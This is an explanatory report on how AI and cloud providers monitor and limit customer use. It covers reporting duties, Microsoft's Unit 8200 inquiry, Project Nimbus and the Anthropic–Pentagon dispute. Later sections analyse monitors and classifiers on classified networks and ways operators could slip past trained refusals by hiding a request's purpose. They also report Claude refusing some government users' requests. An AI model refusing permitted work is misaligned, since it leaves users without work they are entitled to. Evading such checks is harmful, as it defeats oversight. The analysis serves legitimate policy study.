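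In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, giving the customer's name, address, source of payment and network addresses (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). The reporting duty covered training runs, so it would not have required companies to report a customer who used a finished model for an attack.

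The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the one behind the reporting duty in January 2025. The identity checks came from an earlier order, based on a national emergency over cyberattacks. The president extended that emergency in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026), so the identity checks still seem to have a legal basis. But the department appears not to have finished or withdrawn the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

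The US has since adopted a different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must check who owns their customers. Previously, US export controls let data centres rent computing power to such customers remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

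According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power used in export law. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule covers running models as well as training them, but it depends on where the customer is headquartered and very little on what the customer does. The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. To rely on it, a data centre would have to know what the chips were being used for, and its only evidence may be what the customer tells it.

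China goes further by requiring providers of services that generate or alter content to verify each user's identity, for instance through a phone number or an identity card number.

### When a provider calls the police

US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to look for it, and no similar US duty covers weapons or planned violence. The Stored Communications Act lets the services it covers give content to the authorities if the services believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but it is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. In China, providers of public AI services have a much broader duty to report illegal use, which can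 include political speech that Chinese law forbids.

Outside China, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report dangerous use to a government. In 2025 OpenAI said that a small team of trained reviewers reads conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. The team could refer a case to the police if it saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account after detecting conversations about gun violence. It did not contact the police because it judged that the conversations showed no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the person behind the account carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

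Lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that OpenAI staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). On 21 September, British Columbia announced its own suit in California over what *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) describes as a failure to notify the authorities. The province argues that one phone call to the federal police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

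OpenAI's detection worked, since it found the account. The dispute is about whether the conversations justified calling the police, and outsiders can't judge that without reading them. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A call also might not have prevented the shooting, since the police would have had to act on conversations from about eight months earlier.

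OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. In February it told the Canadian government that it might now refer a user who had not named a target, a method and a time, and that it would have reported this account under the new criteria. If the courts decide that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn, other providers will have good reason to report much more than they do now. California's Supreme Court imposed a comparable duty on psychotherapists in 1976, but a provider's reviewers, unlike therapists, have not met the person and have only the text to judge from.

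### Warnings between companies

AI companies also warn one another. For example, OpenAI's report led Anthropic to the account in Kenya. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and a company can decide case by case what to pass on.

Sharing information between companies is most useful against someone who divides a project among several services. Egan and Heim proposed it for cloud companies for this reason, but warned that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from liability when they follow its rules for sharing information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. AI companies have no comparable general protection for sharing information about misuse.

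### What happened when banks had to report

US financial institutions must report transactions they suspect involve crime. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, even if they don't look suspicious.

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks filed reports. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in filings. Customers responded by splitting their cash into deposits below $10,000, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime in itself.

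People disagree about how useful the reports are. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed a group of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports. The banks had an interest in a low figure, and a report that nobody follows up on may still help an investigator who searches the database years later. A US Government Accountability Office survey of six federal agencies, published in 2020, found that more than 72% of law enforcement staff had used some type of bank report in their investigations.

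Banks have an incentive to report too much. A bank loses little by reporting an innocent customer, but may pay a large fine for missing a criminal. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this as a problem of "crying wolf". If the fines are too high, banks report almost everyone, and investigators can no longer tell which customers a bank really suspects.

An AI provider could produce far more reports than banks do. In the earlier illustration, two classifiers in sequence left about 1,800 alarms a day, or about 660,000 reports a year if the provider reported them all. A provider afraid of being sued might instead report everything the first classifier flagged, about 365 million exchanges a year. That is almost 80 times the number of suspicious activity reports FinCEN receives, and nearly all of them would be false alarms.

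A law could require reports only after a human investigator had confirmed a suspicion of dangerous use. That would keep the number of reports manageable, but a company that investigated very little would have very little to report. Its investigators could also confirm less if the company retained no data. To prevent this, the law would have to require a minimum level of monitoring, which raises the privacy objections.

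### Privacy, cost and displacement

Lu argues that the US government could probably make cloud companies disclose usage figures such as processing power and training time. Making them disclose encrypted content might be an unconstitutional search, and making them write tools to decrypt it would probably be compelled speech. A company that monitors customers for its own purposes acts as a private party, but if it does so only because the government requires it, a court may treat it as the government's agent. A legal duty to scan conversations could therefore be harder to defend in court than the voluntary scanning that providers already do.

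Reporting also reduces users' privacy. People who fear a police report may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some whom the conversation might have calmed.

The banking precedent suggests that a reporting duty could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial-crime rules cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. They expect their scheme to cost much less per company, because it would apply to few customers and mostly to large cloud companies that can afford it. That is reasonable for a scheme about training, but a duty to look for forbidden use would have to cover nearly everyone, because such use may need only a few chips or a single account.

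Companies raised similar complaints about the 2024 draft rule. The internet infrastructure group i2Coalition (2024) expressed "grave concerns" about its effects on businesses, privacy-minded users, and national security. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but predicted that the measures would not work. Others warned that honest foreign developers would move to cloud companies outside the US to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Heim and colleagues accept that, for the same reason, their own scheme would need other countries to join.

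The November 2026 rule partly addresses this objection because it applies to advanced American chips even when they are rented in another country. A Chinese company could still avoid it by renting Chinese chips or staying below the threshold. The rule adds up computing power across data centres that are linked to work as one, so a customer could apparently rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected ones, much as bank customers once split their deposits.

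## What have cloud companies found when they investigated military customers?

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the Israeli military's cloud services after investigating whether an intelligence unit was using them for mass surveillance. Microsoft did not open any of the unit's files, so the case is a good test of how much a cloud company can learn about a customer from its own business records.

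The services ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where customers rent storage, computing power and AI tools for tasks such as translation. Press reports identified the customer as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israel much as the National Security Agency does for the United States.

### The first reports and the May review

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing internal Microsoft data, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the AP's later summary in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages collected through mass surveillance, then cross-checked them with its own AI systems for choosing air strike targets. The data linked several Azure subscriptions, which are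 accounts used to buy services, to Unit 8200.

Microsoft (2025) replied in May that it and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no sign that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. They had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. But Microsoft admitted that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on government clouds supplied by other companies, and the review didn't cover these uses.

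Those gaps make the claim about targeting harder for Microsoft to check. Microsoft pointed out that armies usually run surveillance and operations on their own software or on software from defence suppliers. If the military translated a call on Azure and then fed the text to a targeting system on its own machines, Microsoft could have seen only the translation job.

### The Guardian's report on Unit 8200

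On 6 August The Guardian and two partners published a much more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects on its own servers. After the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, engineers from both sides built a separate area within Azure, where the unit began storing the calls of millions of people. Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

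By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though the reporters couldn't tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the stored calls to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several others defended the project, saying it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to surveil civilians. It described its work with the unit as cybersecurity and said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. One intelligence source thought the company's Israeli executives could easily have guessed how the unit was using the services, since it had told them that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio. The Israeli military said it follows international law. After publication, it also said that Microsoft had not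 worked with it on "the storage or processing of data", which seems inconsistent with what Microsoft found next.

### The outside review

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by technical consultants, to examine the new allegations. On 25 September the company's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. The investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

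Smith did not name the unit or say outright that it had broken the rules. Microsoft seems to have been more direct in private. According to Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, The Guardian reported that the company had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms by storing the surveillance data.

### What business records can prove

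The investigators used records including Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's content, and Smith said the company does not do so in this type of investigation.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and usage figures | Which subscription used which service, how much, where and when | What the files contain |
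| Contracts and internal documents | What the customer asked for and what the company agreed to build | Whether the customer gave its real purpose |
| Emails and messages | What employees knew or suspected | What they avoided writing down |
| Interviews | What employees remember and are willing to tell | What they hide, or may not legally disclose |

Usage figures can at least show whether an allegation is plausible. The reporters equated 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, which implies about 128 kilobits per second, a rate typical of music files. A standard mobile-phone format needs only about 13 kilobits per second. If the unit saved a million three-minute calls an hour, it would fill 11,500 terabytes in about five and a half months at 128 kilobits per second, or in four and a half years at 13. The project had been running for about three and a half years, so the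 volume is consistent with the allegation, but it is also consistent with storing about five million hours of drone video at 5 megabits per second.

Records of AI use would narrow the possibilities. A subscription used to transcribe Arabic speech around the clock would probably not be an archive of drone video, though the speech could come from broadcasts or from a smaller number of suspects. Microsoft has not published the usage figures or named the AI services it disabled, so outsiders can't judge how strong its evidence was.

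Mass surveillance is easier to detect from business records than most other forbidden uses because it is large by definition. An officer who uses a single translated call to choose a target adds almost nothing to the bill. This may be why the review produced a finding about storage but none, at least in public, about air strikes. Smith did not mention air strikes in September, nor did Microsoft in its final summary. The claims about them still rest on the journalists' sources.

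The two reviews also show that a company can find no evidence of a violation even when there is some to find. In May, Microsoft had read documents and questioned staff without finding a violation. Four months later, investigators working from similar material found enough to justify switching services off. The main difference was that The Guardian had told them which unit, what kind of data and which country to look for. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* recounts, from The Guardian's report, that Microsoft's engineers were told not to refer to Unit 8200 by name. If so, searching without those details would have been even harder.

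Opening a sample of the files might have shown whether they contained phone calls, if Microsoft could decrypt them. But a cloud company that read a customer's files whenever a newspaper accused that customer of something would alarm the hospitals and banks that use it. Microsoft instead gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and has not disclosed the ministry's reply.

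### What the cut-off achieved

The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off, according to The Guardian's account in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

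An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Other officials told Fabian that the unit had backed up its data and lost nothing. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued instead that losing the ability to store these calls could harm Israel's security.

A US court case has since cast some doubt on the claim that nothing was lost. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the October 7 attack, and their evidence includes six recorded calls. According to CAFE's *Prosecuting October 7th*, copies of the calls reached the US in August 2025, before the cut-off.

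*Evidence at Risk*, from The Yeshiva World, reports that a representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the FBI in writing that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The defendant wants the court to stop the copies from being authenticated, and no ruling has been reported. Both accounts could be true if Unit 8200 backed up its own files but not the Shin Bet's.

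The document also contains a statement from an Israeli agency that Microsoft's cloud held intercepted calls. Microsoft's investigators never obtained such a statement. The document does not establish mass surveillance, since the Shin Bet collected only 50 recordings in this case, from two phone lines belonging to one suspect.

Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the same work to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee group No Azure for Apartheid who lost his job after protests, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that it left most of the military's contract untouched.

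### The outcome in 2026

In spring 2026 Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine its local office. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May that the team was investigating whether local managers had been fully open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The head of the office, Alon Haimovich, left after the inquiry, along with several governance managers. Globes also reported that Microsoft France would temporarily run the office, but company sources denied this to Ynet. If local staff withheld information, headquarters was relying on incomplete records.

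Microsoft closed the wider inquiry on 4 June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and that nobody had opened the ministry's content at any stage. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, and more guidance for staff. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously through the Trusted Technology Review channel.

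*Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that Microsoft also plans to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Such an employee may know the most about a military project but be legally forbidden to describe it to headquarters.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticised the summary for leaving unclear what the military had stored and how it had used it, and for omitting the departures in Israel. No Azure for Apartheid dismissed the summary as "no meaningful update", according to The Canary.

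The ministry is still a Microsoft customer. Globes expected it to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, after defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Microsoft's enforcement may therefore have reduced what the company can see more than it reduced the surveillance.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Amazon and Google won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and its partners that The Wire republished, describes leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The reported terms bar the companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their usual rules, and expose them to legal action and heavy financial penalties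 if they suspend service.

According to a ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This resembles the "all lawful uses" terms in some American contracts.

Israeli officials had foreseen that activists or courts might try to cut off the service. In a 2022 document obtained by +972 Magazine, the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. The Nimbus contract protects against such pressure on the companies, but it can't cancel a foreign court's order.

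The documents also describe a secret signal that Google or Amazon must send if a foreign court makes the company hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. Within 24 hours, the company must pay Israel an amount in shekels made up of the foreign country's telephone code followed by zeros, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1) and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39). If even that would breach the court's order, the company must pay 100,000 shekels, which reveals that a handover took place but not which country ordered it.

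Several former US prosecutors called the arrangement highly unusual and said it could violate US law. The Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with US law. Neither company answered questions about whether it had ever sent such a signal. Amazon said it has no process for getting round its confidentiality duties, and Google called any suggestion of illegal activity false. Israel's Finance Ministry said it was baseless to claim that the ministry makes companies break the law, but would not discuss the terms.

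Google has said that the Nimbus contract is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, according to KQED's *Protesting Project Nimbus*. That describes the contract's purpose but does not rule out other uses. Israeli security sources told reporters that the army had used Nimbus extensively. Amazon said of its customers that it has no "visibility into their workloads".

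Microsoft says much the same about what it can see of its customers, so the companies differ mainly in what they can do once they suspect something. Microsoft could switch services off on partial evidence, while Amazon and Google, if the leaked terms are accurate, could not do so even with complete evidence. Unit 8200 reportedly chose to move its data to Amazon.

### Leaks and journalists

Microsoft already had the usage data that later supported The Guardian's report. According to its own documents from 2023, Microsoft expected the work with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so the account was not obscure. But the company either had no reason to suspect the customer or did not act on one. Journalists gave it a reason, and it opened each of its 2025 reviews after press reports based on leaks. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that the newspaper's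 sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Employees and investors also put pressure on Microsoft. Protesters interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference in May 2025, and 60 investors asked the company in July to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. It is hard to say how much Microsoft would have done in response to the articles alone.

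Leaks are an unreliable way to enforce a rule because somebody has to know about the use, object to it and risk losing a job or going to prison. A project on the scale of Unit 8200's archive involves many engineers and several years of correspondence, but a small team running a translation model might produce almost nothing to leak. Microsoft's anonymous channel lowers the risk for employees, but the company still decides whether to investigate and what to publish.

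Another case began with leaked records in December 2026. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* describes a complaint to the Dutch data protection authority about Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. The complainants, The Rights Forum and Eko, say a whistleblower's technical logs show that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed the logs. The Israeli unit that runs the app says it complies with national privacy rules. On the same day, Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that a coalition of legal and human rights groups had sent Microsoft a second warning about its Israeli contracts.

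Microsoft told Anadolu that it does not monitor customers' workloads for data protection reasons, but that it would answer regulators' questions. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand access to personal data from a company it is investigating. If the Dutch authority takes up the complaint, it could ask to see the kind of content that Microsoft and Covington did not open.

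## Can limits on military use be checked on classified networks?

When Microsoft investigated the Israeli military, it could consult its own bills and emails. A company whose model runs on a classified network may have less evidence to consult, because the customer and its contractors run the service. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has made public an unusual amount of detail about such arrangements.

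### How a model gets onto a classified network

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so an officer's request never reaches the developer's servers. The developer hands over a copy of the model instead. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Gov, a line of models for national security users that the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

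Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The model does not change once it is in service. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so any change requires training a new model, which has to pass the tests again.

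Prompts on a classified network may name informants or describe a planned raid. A log of them is as secret as the prompts, so the company that made the model may never see it. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, but clearance alone does not give access to the logs. A cleared person also needs a reason to see a particular secret, and the government decides whether the reason is good enough.

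Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score and records it. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores, so the customer holds the evidence about its own conduct. The court found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

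In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all the restrictions with a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was written without anticipating the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

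On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that it had expressed concern to Palantir about the use of Claude in the raid. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a sensitive operation had made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

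The record in the California case doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no known action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Michael's own memorandum described the contractor's terms as clearly permitting the use.

Asking a contractor was one of the few ways Anthropic had to find out how the military was using Claude. The Pentagon then cited the question as evidence that the company was a security risk, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask how their own systems are being used.

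Michael also objected to a proposal he said Anthropic's leaders had made in December 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either of the two limits. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits in its usage policy.

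On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

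### Two courts reach different results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and a different court reviewed his use of each. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description.

By then the Pentagon had largely dropped its original warning about hidden access to Claude. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and said instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert attacks, not at suppliers who argue openly about a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from any company it chooses.

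The other law, from 2018, is broader. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in military supply during a war. That month, Axios reported, Anthropic argued that it had no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model.

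On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

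The majority also observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

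Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the law also refers to sabotage and malicious functions. On that reading, the law would not apply to a contractor that openly enforces an agreed restriction. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

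The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. In practice, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has overturned rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive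 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

### Refusing and recording

The courts were mostly concerned with what Anthropic might do to a model before delivery. The Pentagon can test for that, but a model could behave differently in a situation its testers didn't think to try. Lin noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates undetected. The Pentagon therefore has to trust Anthropic about some of the model's behaviour, just as Anthropic has to trust the Pentagon about how the model is used.

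A limit that a developer trains into a model works wherever the model runs. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse to choose people for attack without human approval, a copy on a classified network would refuse too, although nobody at Anthropic would see the request. But the model can judge a request only from the prompt and any connected data. An operator could leave out the purpose, or say that an officer had already approved the attack.

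Trained limits can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A military unit under fire may not be able to wait for a fix, as a public health office usually can.

Monitoring that only records scores after the fact cannot interrupt an operation, so an army should find it easier to accept. But it also cannot prevent a forbidden use, and it will deter one only if someone reads the scores and is willing to act on them. On the available evidence, Claude Gov's monitor only records scores, and whether anyone in the government reviews them is not public.

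### What OpenAI says it can verify

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on 28 February, the day after the order against Anthropic. Its three red lines cover mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claims its red lines are more enforceable than Anthropic's because they don't depend on a usage policy alone.

Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, including classifiers that it runs and updates. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

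In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence because he was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company was losing, but readers can test his claim against OpenAI's own description.

Some of the terms are fairly easy to check. OpenAI would know if it had delivered a model to run on a drone. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI could check that promise against its customer list, although another unit could still run a request for one of them.

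The red line on weapons is much harder to check. Suppose an analyst pastes in 60 intercepted messages and asks where a militia commander will probably sleep on Thursday. The answer could go into an intelligence report, help police arrest him or be used to target a missile strike. A classifier could recognise that the request is about a person's location, but a great many innocent requests on a military network would also be about people's locations.

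To separate analysis from targeting, the classifier would need information about who or what receives the answer. If the answer goes to a weapon, the classifier would also need information about whether a person decides before the weapon fires. OpenAI's red line on weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, so the input would also have to include which policy applied to the weapon and whether a senior official had approved an exception.

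Keeping a model in the cloud makes fully autonomous weapons less practical but not impossible. OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment rules them out because they would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio. But where the connection is reliable, a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon without anyone reviewing them.

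On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons. The ban includes tracking them with personal data bought from companies, which is useful because buying data is a loophole in many privacy rules. A classifier might flag a file with 5,000 American home addresses. A list of phone identifiers and map coordinates would be harder to flag because it may not reveal anyone's nationality. The classifier also can't determine whether an analyst meant to track Americans or collected their data by accident while looking for someone else.

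### Who sees an alert, and who can overrule it

OpenAI does not say who receives the classifiers' alerts. If the alerts go only to the Pentagon, OpenAI's position is close to Anthropic's with Claude Gov. If they go to OpenAI's cleared staff, the staff could ask questions and look at the surrounding requests, which would be a real improvement.

A cleared researcher who found a violation would then have to persuade someone to act. They couldn't describe it to colleagues without clearances, and could go to prison for telling a journalist. The executives who decide whether to end the contract might hear only that there is a problem. Microsoft had a similar problem with employees whose foreign clearances may have kept them from telling headquarters what they knew. Leaks started Microsoft's inquiries, but leaking would be riskier for anyone on an American classified project.

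OpenAI controls the safety software, which suggests that it could block a flagged request even if the Pentagon objected. Its stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract, but when a contract permits "all lawful purposes", the two sides might disagree about whether there had been a breach.

The September ruling makes blocking riskier for OpenAI. The company says it can update its classifiers while the military is using the service, which would give it more continuing control over its system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If a supplier's motive doesn't matter, this control seems to fit the majority's definition of a supply chain risk at least as well as Anthropic's training did. OpenAI has avoided the label because it accepted the contract term the Pentagon wanted, but it might lose that protection if its classifiers stopped an operation the Pentagon considered lawful.

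| Limit | Can it stop a request? | Would the supplier learn of a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term alone | No | Only if the customer, a contractor or a leaker reveals it |
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes, if the prompt gives enough away | Not unless the customer reports the refusal |
| Claude Gov's monitor | No | No; Anthropic can't read the scores |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Apparently, if OpenAI sets them to block | Possibly, through its cleared staff |

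OpenAI can probably verify where its models run and which classifiers are checking the traffic, which is more than Anthropic could do. The announcement contains no test results and doesn't explain how an outsider could confirm the rest. "Independently" is also a strong word for a check that depends on the customer for clearances and most of the facts. Even a complete record of OpenAI's service would omit whatever the Pentagon did with another company's model.

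### The terms for other suppliers

On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Companies that want this work now start from that language, and any further limits depend on what they can negotiate. A company that gets no further limits has very little to monitor. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said at the February meeting that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

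### Should a supplier set limits at all?

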